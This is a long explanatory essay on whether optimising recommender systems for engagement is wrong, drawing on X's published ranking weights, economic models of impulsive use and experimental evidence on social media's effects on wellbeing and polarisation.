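# The ethics of recommender systems and the engagement economy: is it wrong to optimise for attention?

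## What are recommender systems and the engagement economy?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. They pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the songs in a Spotify playlist and the products that Amazon suggests. Recommender systems began as experimental email and news filters in the early 1990s. Amazon brought them into online shopping in 1998, and Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006. TikTok, which launched internationally in 2018, fills its main screen almost entirely with recommended videos, whether or not the user follows their creators.

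Many of these systems aim for engagement, which means measured user behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, comments, shares and return visits. They do this for commercial reasons. In the attention economy, companies give people a service in exchange for access to their attention, then sell that access to advertisers. "Engagement economy" is another name for the same market that emphasises what the companies measure.

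### Attention as a scarce resource

The idea that people need to economise on attention is older than the web. The economist Herbert Simon set it out in a 1971 essay on designing organisations for an information-rich world, and Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces the main passages. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as a growing population of rabbits uses up lettuce. As a result, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people have to allocate their attention among all the things that could take it up.

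Simon drew two further conclusions. First, the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He suggested that friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions. Second, an information system reduces the load on the people around it only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. A well-designed system for managers cuts the time they must spend receiving information.

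A recommender system seems to meet Simon's rule, since it takes in thousands of posts and passes on a few dozen. But Simon's system was meant to save its user's time, whereas the owner of an advertising-funded feed earns more when the user stays longer. The same kind of filtering can therefore be used to keep the user there longer.

The owner's incentive comes from a two-sided market, in which a business brings two groups together and sets a separate price for each. Newspapers and commercial television worked this way long before the internet. On a social media platform, users pay nothing and advertisers pay for access to them, or more exactly for a chance to influence where their attention goes. A rough formula for the income is:

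revenue = users × hours per user × advertisements per hour × price per advertisement

A hypothetical platform has a million users who each spend half an hour a day on it, see 40 advertisements an hour, and bring in half a cent per advertisement. It earns $100,000 a day. If better ranking increases that time to 33 minutes, it earns $110,000. The company could also show more advertisements per hour, but that makes the service worse and may drive users away. Longer visits have no such obvious drawback, and they also produce more data about each user, which helps advertisers target their advertisements and so can raise the price.

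In a 2025 review of the economics of attention, quoted by Conversable Economist, George Loewenstein and Zachary Wojtowicz say the average person spends about six and a half hours a day on the internet. They count search and social media among the most profitable businesses that earn their revenue through "user engagement". Some recommender systems belong instead to subscription services, which collect the same fee whether a customer watches for one hour or thirty, though they still want the customer to renew. The argument over optimising for attention is mostly about recommender systems funded by advertising.

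### How a feed works

X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because it has published much of its code. Its documentation from May 2026 describes the stages of its "For You" feed (X, 2026). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, citing TechCrunch, reports that in August X released a codebase 10 to 15 times larger, including the parameters that weight different signals. The live service may not run exactly this code, but the design is typical of large platforms.

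When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others are from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find the second kind, one part of the system turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns every post into a list of the same length. A search then picks out the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Finally, the system removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

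A neural network adapted from the one behind X's chatbot Grok then uses the user's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to like, reply to, repost, click on, share or linger over each candidate post, or to follow its author. It also estimates how likely they are to mark the post "not interested", mute or block its author, or report the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the later code, counts about sixty such predictions per post.

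The system then combines the predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sum runs over all the possible responses. Welcome responses have positive weights and unwelcome ones negative weights.

The system sorts posts mostly by score, with some corrections. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent, so that one busy account cannot fill the feed. Posts from strangers keep 75 per cent. The system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35. The extra posts allow for a later check that removes some for breaking rules. Advertising also affects the order, because the software that inserts advertisements can rearrange ordinary posts after ranking so that no advertisement sits beside unsuitable material.

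As the user scrolls, the system records what happens. It uses these records to make its next predictions, and engineers use them to retrain the model. This creates a feedback loop, because the model learns only about posts that earlier rankings showed to someone. A post that starts with a low score is therefore unlikely to get the views that could show that the score was wrong. X's code slightly offsets this by moving one little-seen post from a small account up to about fifteenth or sixteenth place.

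People who write posts also learn from the results. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from December 2026, Mick reports that X now labels posts that push readers to reply and, according to its published description, gives them no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm from the public code that the no-credit rule was active.

### What the weights do

A small, invented example shows how much depends on the weights. The model has estimated four probabilities for each of three posts that one user might see.

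| Post | Like | Reply | Share | Hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| An angry political claim | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| A guide to mending a bicycle brake | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

We can now apply three sets of weights. With a weight of 10 on replies, for instance, the political claim scores (1 × 0.08) + (10 × 0.15) + (1 × 0.02) − (2 × 0.05) = 1.50.

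| Weights for like, reply, share, hide | Photograph | Political claim | Guide | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −2 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.18 | Photograph |
| 1, 10, 1, −2 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 0.36 | Political claim |
| 1, 1, 10, −2 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.90 | Guide |

The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in every row. Only the value the platform puts on each response changes, and each change brings a different post to the top. Penalties also affect the ranking. If the platform keeps the weight of 10 on replies but changes the weight on hiding from −2 to −25, the political claim falls to 0.35 and the photograph leads again at 0.46. Facebook changed its weights in 2018, when it gave more weight to comments and other interactions between people.

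X uses a neural network to predict what users will do, but people set the weight for each predicted action as a constant in a configuration file. X says in its documentation that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and relies mostly on the neural network, which is true of the predictions but not of the weights. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relayed the August values that Business Insider had read from the code: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

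As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, and do not count actions that other people have already taken. Many users misunderstood this and concluded from the weight on reports, −234, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report takes 0.0234 off a post's score, roughly what a 5 per cent chance of a like adds.

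The weights also change over time. In 2023, when Twitter first published ranking code, a reply had 54 times the weight of a like, judging by the figures in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*; in August 2026 the ratio was 10. *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X changed its code in July 2026 to favour people who follow each other. The change added 15 to the reply weight for their original posts. According to Mick, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. The weight on a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79. The ratio matters because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order of the posts unchanged.

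### Engagement and amplification

Engagement is behaviour, whereas attention is a state of mind and satisfaction is a judgement. A platform can log that a post stayed on the screen for forty seconds, but not whether the reader was absorbed, was appalled or had put the phone down. Engagement therefore serves as a measurable proxy for a goal that is hard to measure.

Engagement combines several measures, which platforms can weight differently. X's formula lowers a post's score for expected annoyance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 version, because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they do not want. Two companies can both "optimise for engagement" and run very different feeds, so a moral judgement on the practice has to allow for those differences.

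Critics often charge that platforms amplify bad material. Amplification is the extra reach that ranking gives an item compared with a stated baseline, so whether a platform has amplified a post, and by how much, depends on the baseline. Suppose 300 people see a post in a feed ranked for engagement. That is three times the 100 who would have seen it in a feed ordered by time, but half the 600 who would have seen it in a feed ranked by likes alone.

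The usual comparison is with a feed ordered by time, which is simple and familiar. But it isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post constantly or when their followers are awake. A service like YouTube has an enormous catalogue and many viewers who follow hardly anyone, so it isn't clear what a time-ordered version would contain. It is also hard to separate the effect of ranking from users' own choices. When thousands of people pass on a rumour, its reach depends on their choices as well as the ranking, which influenced who saw it in the first place.

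Places near the top of a feed are also limited. If people look at the same number of posts however the feed is ranked, a change in ranking can only give some posts more views by giving others fewer, so any change amplifies something. Critics therefore have to argue that a platform amplifies the wrong things, or does so for the wrong reason, and explain which feed would have been better.

### Harm to others, and what "responsible" means

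An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. If a feed spreads a false rumour that a restaurant has poisoned its guests, the owner loses business, even if they have never used the platform or advertised on it.

A user who regrets an evening spent on the feed is a party to the exchange. Objections on the user's behalf therefore have to appeal to something other than harm to third parties, such as autonomy, a person's ability to set and pursue their own ends.

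When we ask who is responsible for the restaurant's loss, "responsible" can mean four things, and disputes about platforms often switch between these meanings.

It may mean only that someone caused the harm, which a person can do and still be completely innocent. The user who invented the rumour, the users who passed it on, the engineer who raised the weight on replies and the manager who approved the change all caused it.

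People are blameworthy for an act if they deserve moral criticism for it, which requires some knowledge and control as well as a causal role. The inventor of the rumour knew that it was false. The engineer may have been unable to foresee the new weight's effect, or may have read an internal study that predicted it. The engineer's causal role is the same either way, but having read the study would make the engineer more blameworthy.

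Someone can also have a duty to repair a harm without deserving blame for it. A person who slips on ice and breaks a neighbour's window has done nothing wicked, but most people would say they should replace it. Similarly, a company that profits from a system that occasionally ruins a bystander might owe a correction or compensation, even if all its employees acted decently.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. Statutes and precedents determine who is liable, which may not match who is morally to blame. For example, courts hold manufacturers liable for some defective products without proof of fault, and a legislature can shield a company from lawsuits over conduct that deserves blame.

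The main question is whether it is wrong to optimise for attention. Optimising for attention means building and running a recommender system whose ranking objective, the quantity it maximises, is engagement, because engagement brings in advertising money. The answer depends on how the practice affects users and everyone else, whether the bargain with users is fair, and what other ranking objectives were available. Whether particular people are to blame depends on what they knew, when they knew it and what they could have changed.

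Either charge can be true without the other. The practice might be wrong even if its first designers sincerely and reasonably believed that people click on what they value. An executive who approves a new ranking for the revenue, expecting it to harm teenagers, deserves blame even if the harm never occurs.

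## Does engagement show what users want?

Builders of recommender systems can defend engagement ranking by arguing that what people choose to watch, read and reply to reveals what they prefer. On this view, a system that maximises engagement serves people by giving them more of what they prefer.

The defence starts from the need to choose which posts each person sees. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that about 42 million people used Twitter each day and wrote some 400 million posts, while each read only a few hundred. An instruction to "keep people entertained" doesn't settle which post to show one person at one moment, so the company needs a quantity it can measure. Clicks and viewing times are plentiful and arrive within seconds.

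What users click and watch may be a better guide to what they want than what they say. Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices a revealed preference, and they usually trust it over a stated one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons: what people say may not predict what they do, and they may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who tells a survey that they want documentaries may watch football every night, and an engineer who filled their feed with documentaries would be overruling them. Viewers could also spend the hour on something else, and nobody forces them to stay, so if they do, the feed is presumably better than the alternatives.

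Most of the dispute is about the step from choice to preference.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question whether engagement reveals users' preferences. The platform in their model wants only to make its users happy, but it can see only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

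In the model, two selves share control of each user. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, allowing for the time the impulsive self will waste.

Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
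- *W* is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead, which we can set at 1 per item.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it loses interest, the user gets nothing more from the feed but can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. Adding the parts gives:

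average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose a feed starts with v = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The user looks at five items on average and gains 1 from each before leaving. The platform could double the session's length in at least three ways.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Net value to user |
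|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Padded out | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

A platform that records only session length can't tell the last three feeds apart. One doubles what the user gets from a visit, another leaves the user no better off than if they had never opened the app, and the third is padded. The impulsive self plays no part in the padded feed. A user who wants to learn a repair might sit through a long series of videos when one short video would have been enough, and each decision to continue is sensible given what the platform offers. So engagement can be misleading even when people have perfect self-control.

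If the platform makes the feed slightly more moreish, raising p to 0.85, the net value drops below zero and the user quits. The company sees engagement rise with each increase, then fall to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement is highest at the setting that leaves the user with a net value of zero.

Moreishness isn't always bad, though, because gripping items are often better too. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.8. At p = 0.5 the user sees six items and gets a net value of 6.5, both higher than at the starting point. At p = 0.8 the user sees nine items, but the net value is back to 5. At p = 0.9 the user sees 14 items and the net value is only 0.5. As p rises, sessions keep getting longer, but users become happier only at first and then less happy.

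The builders' argument therefore holds under certain conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Finding out whether a real feed meets those conditions requires evidence from outside the model.

### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured the gap between how much people use their phones and how much they would choose in advance to use them. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then randomly assigned two treatments.

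One experiment paid people $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This persistence suggests that use is partly a habit, in which scrolling now increases people's demand for it later.

The other treatment let people set daily time limits on their own apps that took effect the next day. They usually couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to use the feature, yet 78 per cent set limits that actually restricted them and kept using them into the last weeks of the experiment. App use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People don't normally pay to have fewer options, so this is good evidence that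 many expected to use the apps more than they wanted to.

The researchers then estimated how much use would fall if self-control problems disappeared. They started with the 22-minute fall and accounted for habit, since using less today weakens the habit and so reduces use later. Their model attributes 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use, to self-control problems.

Participants vary widely around the average. Restating the results in *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. When asked about their phone use in general, about 42 per cent wanted no change, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

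The 31 per cent does not measure the effect of engagement ranking, because the experiment did not change the feeds and the six apps included web browsers. People can spend longer than they intend on messages from friends or a news site without a ranking algorithm. The participants were also volunteers, recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram early in the pandemic, and the researchers helped them set their limits. Short video has since become far more common. Some corrections would raise the estimate. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the effect of self-control problems grew.

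People who use YouTube more than they want to can still be much better off for having it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They cite estimates that a single platform produces between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

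### The value of personalisation

Those estimates cover whole platforms, most of which would still be useful with a worse ranking. The best recent evidence on what ranking itself adds comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) models viewing using the records of about two million American subscribers over five weeks in early 2025. It uses the model to simulate simpler recommenders, and measures engagement as the chance that a subscriber watches something on a given day.

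Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16 per cent, and showing everyone the most popular titles would cut it by 12 per cent. Matrix factorisation, an older form of personalisation that infers tastes from patterns in who watched what, would cut it by 4 per cent. The popularity list and matrix factorisation would also concentrate viewing on far fewer titles. To check the model, the researchers ran an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent for groups of about a million subscribers each. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with how they actually switched.

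The study is also evidence against the suspicion that people simply watch whatever a platform puts in front of them. Zielnicki and colleagues compared subscribers who received a recommendation with average subscribers who didn't. Only 6.8 per cent of the difference in viewing came from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. The rest came from finding people who were already more likely to watch the title, or who responded to the recommendation more than most, which suggests that the system had learned something about people's tastes.

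But the study uses engagement to measure the benefit of recommendations, so it can't show whether engagement is a good measure of benefit. The researchers think higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but they "refrain from making precise claims about the user value of personalized recommendations". Five of the six worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor. Netflix viewers also pay a subscription and pick a title from a page, which gives their reflective preferences more influence than an endless feed does.

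Shopping is a more direct test because buyers show how much they value something by paying for it. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantial consumer surplus compared with showing everyone the same list of bestsellers, though the gains were uneven. Personalisation can clearly help people, but results from shops and film libraries don't show what happens in a social media feed.

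### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's feed directly, recruiting 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. A browser extension covered the ranked page during collection so that participants wouldn't see it beforehand. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

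The time-ordered feed already reflects whom each person chose to follow, so any difference between the two sets shows what the ranking added. The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the time-ordered feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with time-ordered feed |
|---|---|
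| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

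The last two rows matter most for the builders' defence. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer, but users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose, and they liked its political choices less than what they would have seen in a chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by stated preference, keeping the ten that each person most wanted from the roughly twenty that person had rated. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this side effect. Both results come from an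 exploratory analysis with very few tweets to choose from, and a platform choosing from thousands might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

The effect sizes also come from a ranking system that X no longer uses. Since February 2023, X has replaced its ranking model and lowered the weight on a reply relative to a like. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole.

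Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. The data are from September and October 2024, before X published its 2026 code. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values that the ranking boosted (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication Republicans had a slight positive match.

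Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are part of the reason. The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, whichever party they supported. The posts they replied to hardly fitted at all, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. This makes sense if people often reply to object. A ranking that counts these replies as interest will keep showing users posts they object to. The evidence for this mechanism is thin, since it rests on 961 actions by 149 people and the researchers didn't test it experimentally.

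### Which choices should count?

The time limits in *Digital Addiction* are harder for a defender of engagement ranking to dismiss than the Twitter audit. Much of the audit is a survey, and the defender could reply that people say they dislike angry politics but read it anyway. The time limits were choices too, since people restricted their own future use and would give up money to keep doing so. A person might choose on Monday to limit Tuesday's Instagram use to thirty minutes, then want an hour when Tuesday comes. A platform that trusts what people do still has to decide which of these choices to follow, and engagement data include only the one made on Tuesday.

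Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. That isn't always right, because people sometimes make plans that are too strict. Someone who resolved to read only serious news may enjoy a dog video and not regret it. A reflective preference is what a person would choose on consideration and still stand by afterwards, so a plan alone doesn't establish one. Allcott and colleagues usefully distinguish engaging features from addictive ones. Both increase use, but people choosing in advance would keep only the engaging ones.

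Despite this criticism, engagement data are good evidence of which film or song a person will choose next, and that is often enough when the person has already decided to watch something. Likes and reposts seem to be better evidence of what people value than replies are. Return visits are more informative than time spent, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish rather than good.

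Return visits are also an imperfect measure of what users want. In the model, the reflective self correctly predicts its future use, but participants in *Digital Addiction* underestimated theirs by about 4 per cent. People may also return because their friends are there and leaving by themselves would cut them off, even if they would prefer that nobody used the platform.

Engagement data can also reveal impulsive use. A platform can suggest a break and see how many people leave at once. People who are still interested will carry on, so if many leave, that suggests the feed was keeping people who had already had enough. Similarly, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching. When a platform uses engagement to learn about its users in this way, a rise in engagement may be a reason to change its approach.

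I would give a survey answer more weight than a click in judging whether an evening on the feed was worth it, if surveys didn't differ so much in how their questions are asked.

When users are asked about the whole evening after a session ends, they answer at a calmer moment, whereas a click records a reaction to one item. But a quick "do you want more like this?" takes about as much thought as a like, and nothing stops users from giving a flattering answer. Surveys are also much rarer than clicks, so a platform can't rely on them for every post. They are more useful as a check on engagement. If changes that lengthen sessions also lower satisfaction, the platform should give session length less weight.

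Someone's viewing history is probably a better guide than a survey to which of two thrillers they will enjoy tonight. But neither a survey answer nor a click is much evidence of what is good for anyone else. The users in the Twitter audit who wanted fewer tweets from their political opponents reported their preferences accurately, but a feed that followed those preferences might still leave them with a more one-sided view of politics.

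The builders' warning about overruling users applies to some people more than others. A platform that ignored clicks for users' own good would be meddling in the lives of participants who were content with their phone use. But other participants lost more than 100 minutes a day to self-control problems, and a platform that follows their every click overrules the choice they made in advance.

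## What harm has ranking for engagement been shown to cause?

A feed can waste part of someone's evening without doing them any lasting damage. Many critics of engagement ranking make a graver charge: that it causes depression, political hatred and false beliefs. They can point to a large body of research, but the studies test three different claims, and each claim needs its own comparison:

- Using social media does harm. Researchers test this by comparing people who use a platform with people who don't.
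- Algorithmic ranking does harm. The comparison here is between a ranked feed and one in some other order, usually by time.
- The engagement objective does harm. A direct test needs two ranked feeds built from the same posts, one that maximises engagement and one that maximises something else.

Social media could do harm even if ranking did none. A teenager may feel worse after seeing photographs of a party she missed, whatever order they appear in. Ranking could also do harm for reasons unrelated to engagement, for example if a platform's owner uses it to favour one political party. Only the claim that optimising for engagement causes harm bears directly on whether it is wrong to optimise for attention, and researchers have tested it less than the claims that social media or ranking causes harm.

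### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

The best-known case against social media rests on trends and correlations. The psychologist Jean Twenge argued in *iGen* (2017) that smartphones and social media were making American teenagers unhappy, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt extended the argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Depression and anxiety among American teenagers began to rise in the early 2010s, as most of them were getting smartphones. The rise was steepest among girls, who use visual platforms such as Instagram more than boys do. In surveys, girls who spend many hours a day on social media are also more likely to report depression than girls who spend little time on it. Haidt adds that even girls who stay off social media may suffer, because they lose touch with their friends once most of their class socialises online.

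Young people's mental health has declined substantially. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* that psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations on a standard measure between 2008 and 2022.

Critics of Twenge and Haidt mostly dispute the cause. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Results from such data can depend on which questions researchers use to measure well-being and which background factors they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of defensible versions of the analysis and examined the full range of results. They concluded that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, which corresponds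 to a correlation of about 0.06. In the same data, regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

Twenge and Haidt replied that this average combines social media with television and computer games, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, Haidt puts the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, or 2 to 4 per cent of the variation. Much of the disagreement over the size of the correlation is therefore about which teenagers and technologies to include.

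Neither figure shows what causes what. The psychologist Candice Odgers made this point in a 2024 review of Haidt's book for *Nature*. She wrote that when studies follow the same young people over time and find a link, it is often that those who already have mental health problems go on to use social media more, or use it differently. She also cited research on 72 countries that found no consistent link between the spread of social media and well-being. That weakens the argument from timing, although a worldwide average could hide harm in some countries.

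Allcott and his co-authors checked how far correlations can be trusted, using survey data and a randomised experiment on the same people. They calculated what they would have concluded from the surveys alone, first by comparing heavy users with light users and then by following individuals over time. Both methods gave answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. If correlations are that unreliable, the strength of a correlation is poor evidence of whether social media is safe or dangerous. The participants were adults, however, and the errors might be different for teenagers.

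### What happens when people quit

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who quits social media, which avoids the problem of distressed people using it more. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The main comparison covered about 1,600 people. Those who quit scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of subjective well-being. They were also less polarised on policy issues and knew less about the news.

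The 2025 study is far larger. In autumn 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so both groups went through deactivation, and their assigned time off the platform differed by five weeks. Before and after, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

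Quitting Facebook improved the combined index by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result is less secure because it misses the threshold the researchers set in advance once they allow for the many other outcomes they tested. Both effects are small compared with several other changes in mood.

| Change | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Quitting Facebook | 0.060 better |
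| Quitting Instagram | 0.041 better |
| Quitting Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 | 0.111 better |
| Average psychological intervention, such as therapy or mindfulness | 0.27 better |
| Young Americans' distress, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 worse |

Averaged over both platforms and all three emotions, the improvement is equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

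The result for young women fits Haidt's account, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and dividing a sample into enough groups will produce a large effect in one of them. On Facebook the benefit came mainly from people over 35, which fits his account less well. Nobody in either experiment was under 18, so the largest trial of quitting social media did not include the people the public argument is mainly about.

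Smaller trials have mostly found effects in the same direction. Seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week have an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, with more weight given to the more precise estimates. The estimates run from 0.02, in a trial with 151 people, to 0.47, in one with 140, a normal spread for small samples. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, also found that people who deactivated their accounts became slightly happier. The paper's pooled estimate, which includes earlier Facebook experiments, is 0.05 standard deviations, close to the 2025 figure.

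These trials compare using Facebook or Instagram with whatever people do instead, which for many is using another app. Allcott and colleagues tracked some participants' phone use. Those who quit Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall, while those who quit Instagram filled all the freed time with other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. If all engagement-ranked feeds were equally harmful, swapping one for another would not improve people's mood, so the trials may understate the effect of giving up all such feeds at once. The trials also can't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who leave Instagram also lose their friends' photographs, their messages and their own audience.

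Facebook's early history shows more clearly that a platform can harm its users without ranking for engagement. The site opened to American colleges in stages in 2004 and 2005, which let Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compare students who already had access with students still waiting for it. In a 2022 paper they estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no News Feed in those years, so the harm must have come from something other than a feed algorithm, perhaps from students comparing themselves with their classmates.

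### Replacing the ranked feed

The main test of ranking on Facebook and Instagram came from a partnership between outside academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting users a time-ordered feed and left the others with the usual ranking (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). The experiment ran for three months around the 2020 American election, with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

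The time-ordered feed led people to spend much less time on the platforms and see more political posts. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that it cut exposure to uncivil content on Facebook by almost half but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation over policy or affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the other party).

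A related experiment changed the mix of sources but kept the ranking. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, again for three months. Participants saw less uncivil language and more content from sources on the other side. None of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, which included affective polarisation and belief in false claims, changed measurably.

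Defenders of platforms have used these results to argue that algorithms are not to blame for America's political divisions. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and other outside researchers (2024) object that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the Facebook feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The comparison group, which kept the usual ranking, therefore had an unusually careful version of it for part of the experiment. Using a separate Meta dataset, the researchers estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent during the emergency period.

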